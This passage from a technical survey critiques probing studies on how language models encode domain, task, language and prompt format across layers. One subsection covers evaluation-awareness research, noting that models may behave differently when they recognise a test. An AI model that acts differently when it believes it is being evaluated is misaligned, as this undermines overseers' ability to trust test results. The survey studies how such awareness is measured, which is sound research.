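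In the same study, Hipolito Garcia and colleagues trained an MLP classifier on Phi-3-mini's full hidden states for 4,000 MMLU questions, with the four domains as labels. They then used its predictions to choose which version of Phi-3-mini should answer each new question. Maths questions went to a version fine-tuned on maths, biomedical questions to a medical version, and law and humanities questions to the original model. The baseline sent every question in a dataset to the version assigned to that dataset's domain. They also compared the MLP with a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier.

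| Dataset | Assigned version | Hidden-state classifier | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (mixed) | 0.683 | 0.665 | 0.668 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.400 | 0.560 | 0.395 |
| MATH (maths) | 0.057 | 0.144 | 0.060 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 0.258 | 0.270 | 0.261 |
| USMLE (medicine) | 0.228 | 0.241 | 0.228 |
| CaseHOLD (law) | 0.487 | 0.492 | 0.487 |
| Average accuracy | 0.352 | 0.395 | 0.350 |

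The 12.3% improvement the paper reports is relative. Accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points, and the two maths datasets account for about 95% of the net gain.

Recognising the domain well can't explain that gain. A classifier that labelled every GSM8K question as maths would send them all to the maths version and score 0.400, the same as the baseline. To reach 0.560, the hidden-state classifier must have sent at least 16% of the questions to another version, which answered them better. The DeBERTa classifier scored 0.395 and probably labelled almost every question as maths. So the result mainly shows that the maths version was a poor choice for many maths questions. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues suggest that this version had overfitted to its training data.

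They also tried giving the classifier only the first layers. It started to beat the baseline once they included layer 26 and did best with all 32. Since the score measures how well the chosen models answered, layer 26 isn't necessarily where the domain becomes readable.

### Task categories in GPT-2

Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, wrote synthetic prompts for sentiment analysis, addition and factual questions. They averaged the activations over all tokens and trained logistic regression to predict the task at every layer of three GPT-2 models. In gpt2-medium, the largest, accuracy climbed sharply in the second half of the network and came close to 90% in the last layers. It rose steadily in gpt2 and peaked around layers 5 and 6 in distilgpt2, a compressed version of gpt2.

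In all three models, the task becomes easier to read with depth. Distilgpt2 has only six layers, so its peak is at or next to the output, although Raja and Vats describe it as lying in the middle layers.

The reported accuracies are less consistent. In a separate test on the final layer, average accuracy was 67% for distilgpt2, 60% for gpt2 and 73% for gpt2-medium. The paper calls this a consistent improvement with scale, although the middle-sized model did worst. The 73% also doesn't match the nearly 90% from the layer-by-layer test, which used the same kind of probe on the same three tasks.

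All these scores beat the 33% expected from guessing, but they are low for such an easy distinction. Additions contain digits, so a word-count classifier should identify them easily. The most likely explanation is that the probes had too few prompts for the 768 or 1,024 coordinates of these models. If so, the rising curve shows that the task becomes more prominent with depth, but not that early layers lack the information.

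### Shared, transition and refinement layers

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues divided a network's layers by their role in multi-task learning, comparing activations between models rather than using probes. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on all their tasks together and a separate copy on each task alone, then compared the multi-task model's activations with those of each single-task model. They reasoned that if the multi-task model's activations on translation prompts resemble those of the model trained only on translation, it encodes what that model learned.

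Their measure of resemblance is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For $n$ prompts from one task, stack the last-token activations of the multi-task model into a matrix $Y$ and those of the specialist into $Z$. The product $K_Y = YY^\top$ is an $n \times n$ table of dot products, which records how similar the multi-task model's activations are for each pair of prompts. $K_Z$ does the same for the specialist. After centring both tables,

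$$\mathrm{CKA}(Y, Z) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_Y K_Z)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_Y^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_Z^2)}}$$

This is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It equals 1 if one model's activations are a rotated, shifted or uniformly scaled copy of the other's.

Before multi-task training, Llama 2's resemblance to the specialists fell with depth and varied widely between tasks. It stayed high for sentiment analysis and closed-book questions and was low for translation and summarisation. After training, the layers fell into three groups. In layers 1 to 9, the shared layers, resemblance was lower than before training for many tasks, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the model forming general representations. In layers 10 to 15, the transition layers, it was high for every task. In layers 16 to 32, the refinement layers, it was somewhat lower but still high.

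This division does not show where task identity can be read, because CKA compares two models on prompts from a single task and does not measure whether one task's activations differ from another's. Centring also subtracts the task's mean activation, and a linear task probe depends on differences between those means. A layer could therefore score 1 for every task whether the tasks' activations were far apart or overlapped.

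In the study's two-dimensional maps, activations already clustered by task at layer 1, with or without multi-task training. In the trained model, the clusters became more distinct starting at the transition layers. But the prompts described the task, so the model didn't have to infer it. On seven tasks left out of training, Zhao and colleagues could no longer identify any transition layers. Their results also come from one model and one fine-tuning method, LoRA, which trains small added matrices, so the boundaries at layers 9 and 15 may not apply to other models.

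### Language identity

Language is the domain label with the most layer-by-layer data. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, probed all 268 layers of six models for five languages (English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese). They trained the probes on the last token of 5,000 sentences per language. Accuracy was near the chance level of 20% at layer 0 and rose by about 76 points at layer 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 20.0% to 99.8%.

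The jump is expected at the last token, since no attention has run at layer 0. Kim and Lee conclude that models separate languages by latent structure and not by surface features such as script, but a layer that only copied some vocabulary to the last position would produce the same jump.

They also report that linear probes reach 99.8% accuracy on average, but their detailed results are lower, with averages across layers from 85.5% in GPT-OSS-20B to 96.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Not every language stays readable through the last layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy for Chinese fell from 96.9% at layer 1 to 59.2% at the last layer. An MLP probe on the same model did 8.5 points better than a linear one on average.

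Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, used more languages but only one model, Llama 3.2 1B. They averaged the activations over all tokens and trained logistic regression on about a million sentences in 200 language varieties. They measured accuracy with the F-score, which combines the share of a language's sentences that the probe finds with the share of its guesses for that language that are right. The average F-score was 0.91 at layer 1 and at least 0.88 in each of the other 15 layers.

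Script probably explains part of this. Thai, the only language in the data written in Thai script, scored 0.99 or 1.00 everywhere. Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored between 0.74 and 0.77.

Two further experiments kept more of the input constant. In the first, Martins and Dunn took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French. In the layers they highlight (1, 8 and 16), about 99% of sentences had activations closest to the average for their own language. So the activations were organised more by language than by content, even in the middle of the network.

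The second test used 70 sentences that are valid in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana". Adding a clearly Spanish or Portuguese sentence in front moved the activations of the ambiguous sentence towards that language. The ambiguous sentence's own words stayed the same, so vocabulary alone can't explain the shift, and the model carries language information from one part of a text to another.

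Other researchers describe the middle or early layers as neutral between languages. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that language information concentrates in the later half of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, based partly on linear probes that exceed 99% only from layer 14 on. That result would hold even if a probe scored 98% at layer 5. The benchmark also finds that the average activations of different languages are least similar in layers 22 to 32 and that language-selective neurons cluster in layers 24 to 28. These findings suggest that language becomes more prominent late in the network, but they don't imply that it is missing earlier.

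*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another method. A transcoder is a trained stand-in for the feed-forward blocks that breaks their computation into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features specific to one language appeared mainly in early and late layers. This is compatible with a probe reading language at every layer, because the features reflect what the feed-forward blocks compute at a given depth, while the probe can also read what earlier layers left in the residual stream.

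Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, investigated which language a model "thinks" in by applying several methods to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. One method compared each state with the typical activations of every language. Another, the logit lens, passed the state directly to the model's output step and checked the language of the resulting words. On non-English prompts, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English, while the comparison with typical activations favoured the languages of the task. The gap was widest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. An activation can lie among the French activations and still produce an English word if the output step is applied too early, so neither result alone identifies the model's working language.

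### Domain and task in expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to look for tasks and domains, because they visibly use different parts for different inputs. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for every token. For an activation $h$, the router usually computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_r h)$$

with one row of $W_r$ per expert, and sends the token to the experts with the highest values. The router is therefore a linear classifier much like a probe, except that the model itself uses the result.

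Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, tested whether expert use identifies the task. He ran 80 prompts through OLMoE, 20 each for code, maths, stories and factual questions. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, so the share of tokens that each expert handled gives 1,024 numbers per prompt. Logistic regression on these numbers named the category correctly 92.5% of the time. The average cosine similarity between two prompts was 0.84 within a category and 0.62 across categories, with simulated random routing between the two. The separation was strongest around layer 13. However, the sample is small, and there is no word-count baseline, so the differences in expert use may only reflect the different words in each category.

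Other studies find little sign that experts specialise by domain. *RouterInterp* (2026) compared how often experts received tokens from different parts of the Pile, a large collection of training text, and found only weak preferences. An earlier analysis of Mixtral likewise found that routing followed syntax more than topic. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that the deep experts of OLMoE specialise in narrow operations, such as closing a LaTeX bracket, rather than in broad subject areas.

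A domain can be easy to decode from routing even when every expert serves all domains and has only weak preferences, because a classifier can add up many small differences. Suppose an expert handles 12% of tokens in code and 14% in prose. One token routed to it is almost no evidence of the domain. Over 1,000 independent tokens, the expected counts are 120 and 140, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the two domains differ by about two standard deviations. With ten independent experts of this kind, they would differ by about six.

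*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* looked for a clearer division by domain among the neurons inside the experts. For each kind of text, including medicine, maths and code, it selected the 6.25% of neurons per layer that contributed most to the experts' output. Across six models, two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. Random selection would give about 6%, so even different domains share more neurons than expected by chance.

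The neurons selected for only one domain were also unevenly spread, with 13–23% of the experts holding 66–83% of them. On new text, those experts received a share of their own domain's tokens 4 to 26 percentage points larger than their share of other domains' tokens. Most of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained when the comparison used only tokens that occur in every domain, so vocabulary is a less likely explanation. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give that the domains use different parts of the network, although they still share many neurons and experts.

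Routing by language follows a different pattern across layers. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave four models the same sentences in English and 12 other languages. They averaged the router's output over each sentence and measured how far it diverged from the English version. Divergence was high in the first and last layers and low in the middle, most clearly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern between English, Chinese and Arabic. The similar routing in the middle layers seems to matter for performance. When Bandarkar and colleagues pushed the middle-layer routers towards experts that the model often used for the same task in English, accuracy in other languages rose by 1–2%. Doing the same in other layers lowered accuracy.

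For medicine and maths the curve was reversed, and divergence from general text was largest in the middle layers. Bandarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that models keep language and subject knowledge in different places. The effect was weaker than for language. Format may also explain some of it, because the medical and maths texts were instructions with answers, while the general texts were plain sentences.

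A layer's routing can reveal the domain even when the model does not need that routing to predict text. Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, trained a 433-million-parameter model in which a router can remove chosen directions from the output of each attention head. The router's settings varied most with the domain at the first layer, 127 times as much as at layer 9. Yet the model predicted text slightly better with routing turned off at the first layer, and far worse with it turned off at layer 9. These results come from a single training run.

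### Truthfulness probes across tasks

If a model encoded every task in the same way, a probe trained on one task should also work on the others. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* with probes that predict whether the model's answer is correct. They trained a probe on each of seven question-answering datasets, using the activation at the end of the answer, and tested it on the other six. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred well among three general-knowledge datasets but poorly to or from biology and maths. Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

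A probe trained on six datasets together did not work well on the seventh, and neither did the best weighted sum of the six individual probes. A more complex classifier with 16 small networks did no better. In a map of the activations, the points clustered first by task and then, within each task, by whether the answer was correct.

These clusters alone can't explain the failure, although Azizian and colleagues suggest they do. Suppose each task added its own constant vector $c$ to the activations, and correctness had the same direction in every task. A probe's score would change from $w \cdot h$ to $w \cdot h + w \cdot c$, which shifts every score in the task equally. The ranking of answers would stay the same, and so would the AUROC that the study reports. For transfer to fail, the direction separating correct from incorrect answers must change between tasks.

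The probe weights do suggest such a change. The cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity transferred better (a correlation of 0.59). But "orthogonal" is too strong a word for these probes. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 would still mean that two probes had a good deal in common.

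The study also trained sparse probes, each limited to a few neurons, and most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their neurons. When several neurons carry similar information, which one a sparse probe uses is almost arbitrary, so the low overlap doesn't prove that the tasks use different neurons.

Correctness may also mean something different in each dataset. A trivia probe could detect that a name is familiar, and an arithmetic probe that the numbers are small. Each would predict correct answers on its own task but not on the other, even if the network used the same components for both. The failed transfer is good evidence against a single, easily readable signal for truth but weak evidence for separate modules.

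### Why the depth profiles disagree

The studies differ in the label, in what they read from each layer, and in the model.

| Study | Label | Reading | Model | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hipolito Garcia and colleagues | Four domains | Spread of the last token's activation | Phi-3-mini | Differences between prompt styles fade from layer 16 |
| Raja and Vats | Three task categories | Average of all tokens | gpt2-medium | Rises to nearly 90% in the last layers |
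| Zhao and colleagues | None; resemblance to single-task models | Last token | Llama 2 7B, multi-task | Highest in layers 10–15 |
| Kim and Lee | Five languages | Last token | Llama-3.1-8B | 20% at layer 0, 99.8% at layer 1, then high |
| Martins and Dunn | 200 languages | Average of all tokens | Llama 3.2 1B | F-score 0.91 at layer 1, then 0.88–0.90 |
| *CLaS-Bench* | Languages | Linear probe | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Above 99% from layer 14 |
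| Bandarkar and colleagues | Language | Average routing weights | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Differences largest in first and last layers |
| Bandarkar and colleagues | Medicine and maths | Average routing weights | Mixture-of-experts models | Differences largest in the middle, but weak |
| Avinash | Four task categories | Share of tokens per expert | OLMoE | Strongest near layer 13 of 16 |
| Taylor | Four domains | Settings of a router for attention | Custom 433M model | Strongest at the first layer |

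The sharpest conflict is over language in the middle layers, where probes read it almost perfectly but routers hardly respond to it. Both can be true of the same activations. Suppose the Spanish version of a sentence gives the same activation as the English one plus a vector $\delta$. The router's scores are then

$$W_r(h + \delta) = W_r h + W_r\delta$$

If $W_r\delta = 0$, the router sends both versions to the same experts, but a probe with weights along $\delta$ can still tell them apart. OLMoE's activations have 2,048 coordinates and each router has 64 rows, so at least 1,984 independent directions have no effect on the router's choice of experts. Language could therefore remain in the residual stream through layers that use the same experts for all languages. The experts might still respond to $\delta$, but we can't tell from routing data whether they do.

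The largest gap for domain and task is between Taylor's peak at the first layer and Avinash's near the end. The routers' inputs may explain part of this gap. Taylor's router receives the average of all tokens, so at the first layer it has the same information as a word-count classifier. OLMoE's router receives one token at a time, so it can send a comma in a Python function and a comma in a story to different experts only after attention has added enough context to the tokens.

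## Controlled prompts: telling the task apart from its format

In most surveys, each label comes from its own dataset, so the task varies together with layout, length and vocabulary. We can write the mean activation of dataset $k$ at some layer as

$$\mu_k = m + t_k + s_k$$

where $m$ is common to all datasets, $t_k$ is the effect of the task and $s_k$ is the effect of everything else about the source, including its format. With one dataset per task, the activations determine only the sum $t_k + s_k$. More prompts from the same datasets would measure the sum more precisely but wouldn't divide it.

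Neuroscientists had the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain scans. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) recommend balancing the confound across the classes before collecting any data. When that isn't possible, researchers often try to subtract the confound's effect afterwards.

### Three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B

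In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied subtraction to the language model Qwen3-14B to find out whether it has distinct internal states for deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation). They used a different benchmark for each type of reasoning and took 250 items from each.

| Label | Benchmark | Items | Options | Model's accuracy |
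|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | Logic questions about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abductive | αNLI | Which hypothesis best explains two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last input token predicted the label with 100% accuracy in cross-validation. A probe for the benchmark necessarily also reached 100%, because the benchmark and the label divide the items into the same groups.

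Sahoo and colleagues then used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the predictions and probed what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, almost chance (33.3%). They conclude that format explains the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

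This doesn't follow, because the procedure would give a score near chance whatever the model represented. An ordinary regression with an indicator for each benchmark leaves residuals $e_i$ that satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in k} e_i = 0$$

for every benchmark $k$, since any leftover average would have gone into that benchmark's coefficient. The benchmark is the label, so all three classes now have a mean of zero. By the equal-means theorem of Belrose and colleagues, no linear probe can then achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients and so leaves a little of the difference between the classes. For the benchmark indicators alone, this is a share of $\lambda/(n_k + \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty and $n_k$ the number of items per class. With $\lambda = 1$ and 250 items, 0.4% of the difference would remain.

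If Qwen3-14B had a neuron that was active on every deductive problem and no others, the regression would predict its value from the benchmark and subtract it, and the probe would still fall to chance. Kim and Lee's language probes would also fall to chance if we regressed out an indicator for each language, but that wouldn't show that Llama doesn't represent Spanish and Chinese differently.

Subtracting the effect of a confound can work when the confound overlaps only partly with the label. Snoek and colleagues decoded gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. Men's brains are larger on average, but many women have larger brains than many men, so a regression can estimate the effect of size separately. When they fitted the regression to all the data before cross-validation, accuracy was still too low, and in some simulations it fell below chance. Fitting the regression within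 each fold removed this bias. That fix wouldn't help the Qwen experiment, because benchmark and label coincide in every fold.

The experiment therefore shows that this design can't distinguish source from reasoning type, but it doesn't show that format explains everything. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the source may remove genuine signal, and they suggest regressing out only option count and response length. But response length depends on the model's reasoning, so if deductive problems need longer arguments, removing length also removes part of what the researchers are looking for. Their other suggestion, comparing kinds of reasoning within a single benchmark such as LogiQA, is better.

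The paper contains a stronger argument for its title. Its labels are imprecise, since some ARC questions may call for deduction or a mix of reasoning types. A probe that detected only the reasoning type would disagree with the label on such questions, but this probe never did. It was probably relying at least partly on the benchmark, though the model could still represent the reasoning type.

### Option count, depth and steering

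Sahoo and colleagues also trained a classifier on the number of options alone and report an accuracy of 33.3%. The figure should be about 67%. Only αNLI items have two options, so the classifier can identify all 250 of them. LogiQA and ARC items both have four, so always guessing the same one of those two datasets gets another 250 right, for a total of 500 out of 750. A score of 33.3% would mean that the option count was useless, yet they cite it as evidence that the count is easy to exploit. One possible cause is a coding error that recorded the same count for every item.

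The probe remained nearly perfect on LogiQA and ARC alone, where every item has four options, so it doesn't need the option count to tell them apart. But the two benchmarks also differ in vocabulary, subject and difficulty, and LogiQA adds a passage to each question.

Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose steadily up to layer 32. The model may work out the kind of reasoning gradually, but surface differences between texts can also make accuracy vary with depth. In *Excess Separability*, a study of whether models have seen test questions during training, Braun (2026) found that baseline accuracy in Pythia models varied by up to 29.1 points between layers, and varied more when the two sets of texts differed more on the surface (a correlation of 0.87 over six comparisons).

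Sahoo and colleagues also tested the model's behaviour by comparing each written solution with short descriptions of the three reasoning types, using the model's last-layer activations to measure similarity. The closest description matched the label 42.5% of the time, which they treat as close to chance and as a sign of a single strategy. With several hundred solutions, the standard error is below two percentage points, so the match is weak but clearly better than chance. A crude similarity measure would also give a low figure even if the strategies differed.

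Finally, they tried steering. They added the difference between two class means to the activations at layer 32 while the model retried up to 15 items it had got wrong. It now answered 40% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same length. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the real one, so

$$p = \frac{5 + 1}{20 + 1} \approx 0.286$$

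On 15 items, the gap is little more than one answer, and the test could easily have missed a real effect. Corrected answers are also a poor measure of reasoning type. With two options, anything that makes the model switch away from a wrong answer corrects it, and with four options, a random switch corrects it one time in three.

### Tests and ordinary use

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, has a similar problem. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, the results are a less reliable guide to how they will behave elsewhere. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for this distinction in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Each probe direction was the difference between two average activations. For one direction, they asked the model whether it was being evaluated and compared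 the activations for the answers "yes" and "no".

Nguyen and colleagues scored the probes on a public dataset of prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The best probes, at layers 24 and 23 of 80, reached AUROCs of 0.829 and 0.816. The layer-23 probe classified 100%, 94% and 81% of the prompts from three deception tests as test-like, but only 37% from a fourth. They conclude that current models internally represent the difference between testing and deployment, and may already represent safety tests as artificial.

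For comparison, prompt length alone scored 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517. None of these controls covers wording or layout. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a word-count classifier on the same dataset, and it scored 0.993. The dataset's testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and its deployment prompts are real user requests, so words like "choices" distinguish the two. Noël's classifier learned from the dataset's labels, which most of the probes did not, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But a direction that responds to multiple-choice wording would do well on this dataset without any information about testing. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that their probe misclassified some users' maths questions as tests when they resembled benchmark problems.

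Devbunova (2026) separated context from format in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, using all four combinations of the two.

| Format | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | First lines of MuTual dialogues | ShareGPT requests |

ShareGPT is a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and MuTual is a benchmark for reasoning about dialogues. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the requests, and Devbunova removed any answers it had added. She also selected original requests that matched the benchmark questions in length.

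She then trained two linear probes on the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and original requests, as is usual in this research. She trained the paired probe on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of each group that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Original requests | Rewritten requests |
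|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The results were much the same at the other layers she reports, between 8 and 31. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on the standard probe, so the probe responds to benchmark layout rather than formality.

Whether the 94.5% are errors depends on what "test" means. A person who saw only the new version of a user's request, with its four lettered options, would probably call it an exam question. A model has to infer its situation from the text, and layout is good evidence. The result shows that the standard probe detects benchmark layout, but it doesn't show whether the model infers from that layout that it is being tested.

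### What the paired probe may be reading

Devbunova takes the paired probe's low error rate as a sign that it learned the context, but the probe may have learned where the prompts came from instead. All the ordinary-use prompts derive from ShareGPT, and none of the tests do. Only the ordinary-use prompts include text written by DeepSeek-V3, so the probe could also recognise the rewritten requests by their style. Devbunova evaluated the probe on a random 20% held out from the same data, where a probe that recognised the sources would score just as well.

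The MuTual lines make this explanation more likely. The probe classified 100% of them as tests, but each is only the opening line of a dialogue, which doesn't test anything without the rest of the dialogue and the question about it. It's hard to see how a model could recognise such a line as part of a test.

The paired probe also failed on new sources. When Devbunova applied it to 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, it classified none of them as tests. Some of these prompts may well look like ordinary requests, but a probe that had learned a general signal for tests should have identified at least a few.

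A control could test whether the probe relies on sources. There are three ways to sort the four groups into two pairs: by context, by format, or diagonally, with benchmark questions and original requests on one side and MuTual lines and rewritten requests on the other. In the earlier square example, a linear probe failed on a diagonal pairing because the four corners lay in one plane. In this model's 4,096 dimensions, the centres of four groups will rarely lie in one plane, and a linear probe can then separate them in any pairing if the groups are compact enough. The diagonal pairing has no useful meaning, so if a probe learned it as easily as the pairing by context, its success on context would show only that it can tell the four groups apart.

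### How the wording changes the direction

Another way to control the source is to put the same text into different framings. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, such as a trial watched by an oversight team or a private chat, and wrapped identical tasks in each of them. With $u_i$ for the average activation under test wording $i$ and $v_j$ for the average under ordinary-use wording $j$, the probe direction is

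$$d_{ij} = u_i - v_j$$

which gives 36 directions per model.

When Noël built a direction twice from the same two wordings, using different tasks, the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of wordings averaged 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. About 27% of the variance was common to all the directions, 40% was specific to the test wording and 32% to the ordinary-use wording. Much of a single direction therefore reflects details of the wording, such as oversight teams or private chats, rather than testing itself. The directions still have a real common part, since random directions in spaces this large are almost perpendicular.

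The wording could also reverse a conclusion about model size. Noël correlated the probe score with the logarithm of the parameter count in four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Depending on the wording, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive values and 15 negative ones. Two earlier studies had reported correlations of opposite sign, both within this range. Four models are very few for a correlation, but when Noël recomputed the slope for each wording on separate halves of the scoring prompts, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78. Noise from the choice of prompts therefore can't explain most of the spread.

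Adding more wordings can help with this, but adding more test prompts doesn't. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine wordings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. With the smaller differences measured in the Qwen2.5 models, no number of wordings would be enough.

Probes for truth also depend on the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one set of arithmetic statements transferred only weakly to factual statements when the prompts had no instructions. When the prompts included instructions to assess truth, the probe's average AUROC on those factual statements was 0.96. Azizian and colleagues' prompts may therefore partly explain the poor transfer they found between tasks.

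### Matched pairs with an unmatched test set

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) builds a probe from 16 matched pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair share a task but differ in framing. For example, one tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probe direction is the average difference between their activations at the last token. The training data contains no benchmark questions, so the probe can't have learned their layout from it.

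The test set lacks this control. Heidari and colleagues scored the direction on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in each of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. But the two datasets also differ in topic, style and length. For a probe direction $d$, the gap between their average scores is

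$$(\mu_{\text{WildChat}} - \mu_{\text{MASK}}) \cdot d$$

and any overlap between $d$ and these other differences adds to it or subtracts from it. If mentioning an evaluator shifts the activations towards formal language, for instance, the probe could separate the datasets by formality.

Heidari and colleagues argue that their matched pairs make this unlikely, but one of their results suggests otherwise. When they averaged the scores over all tokens in Nemotron-49B, the direction still separated MASK from WildChat in the middle layers, but it put MASK on the opposite side of WildChat from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. A direction that measured only whether a prompt is a test should put all three benchmarks on the same side of WildChat.

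They also tried random directions, which stayed near an AUROC of 0.5. This comparison may be too easy to beat. A random direction can score either dataset higher, so AUROCs above and below 0.5 cancel when averaged. The probe also used its best layer, while the control was averaged at each layer. Noël ran a stricter control on the scores from an earlier study of evaluation awareness. He built directions from shuffled labels and applied the original scoring, which used the best layer and counted either orientation. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

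Testing a probe on a new dataset doesn't show whether it relies on the wording of the framings if those framings stay the same. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on framed questions from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, then tested them on the factual questions in SimpleQA. Average accuracy was 0.81 in the Qwen models but 0.54 in Llama-4-Scout. The paper argues that a detector of GSM8K's formatting couldn't have transferred to factual questions. But the SimpleQA prompts used the same framing templates as the training prompts, so a probe that recognised the templates' wording would have transferred too.

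### A design that separates domain, task, format and source

A crossed design includes every combination of the factors. Suppose two exam publishers each provide 250 biology questions and 250 law questions. The model must either answer a question or translate it into Spanish, and it must either choose a lettered option or write out the result. This gives 16 combinations of domain, task, format and source, with 250 prompts in each. Leaving out interactions between the factors, the mean activation for one combination is

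$$\mu = m + a_{\text{domain}} + b_{\text{task}} + c_{\text{format}} + s_{\text{source}}$$

Biology and law now occur equally often with each task, format and publisher. When we subtract the average law activation from the average biology activation, the other effects cancel and only $a_{\text{biology}} - a_{\text{law}}$ remains. In the Qwen experiment, the corresponding subtraction leaves the sum of the effects of reasoning type and source.

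Researchers would have to rewrite many of the questions. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) gives useful rules for turning multiple-choice questions into open ones. The new version should keep the meaning, conditions and amount of information, and must drop phrases such as "which of the following". If a language model does the rewriting, it should rewrite every prompt, including those that keep their format. Otherwise its style would reveal which prompts had changed format, as it could in Devbunova's data.

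A change of format can change which components a network uses, even when the task stays the same. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, and located the components each model used for each version. The more the components for words overlapped with those for digits, the better the model did on sums written in words.

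Even with balanced prompts, a probe may learn a separate cue for each combination of task and format instead of using the intended factor. It should therefore be tested on combinations that were absent from its training data.

| Label | Training prompts | Test prompts | Harder to use as a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | First publisher, lettered options | Second publisher, written answers | Source and format |
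| Task | Biology, first publisher | Law, second publisher | Domain and source |
| Format | Biology, answer the question | Law, translate it | Domain and task |

These splits also keep versions of the same question from appearing on both sides. In a random split, researchers would have to put all four versions on the same side. They should balance the prompts from the start rather than discard some later. Snoek and colleagues found that discarding samples to balance a confound inflated accuracy, because it tended to remove the hard cases.

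Two publishers are a minimum, since they may share habits that a third doesn't. Braun proposes a useful standard for two sets that should differ only in whether the model has seen them. Nobody should be able to guess an item's set from its text alone better than chance. Randomly splitting one pool of questions meets this standard, but taking the sets from two websites usually doesn't.

If the prompts name the task, wording each instruction in several ways would make it harder for a probe to rely on one phrase. To test whether the model can infer the task, the prompts need to contain examples instead of instructions, with the same inputs for both tasks.

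Domain can't meet Braun's standard, because biology questions contain biological words. Researchers can limit this cue by training the probe on, for instance, genetics and criminal law and testing it on ecology and contract law. A word-count classifier and a probe on the average of the layer-0 vectors should get the same split. The layer-0 probe is the stricter baseline, because related words such as "gene" and "species" may already have similar vectors before the first layer runs. If a probe at a later layer does clearly better than both, the model has probably made the domain easier to read than it is from the separate words.

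## Tasks inferred from examples: decoding the task and transplanting it

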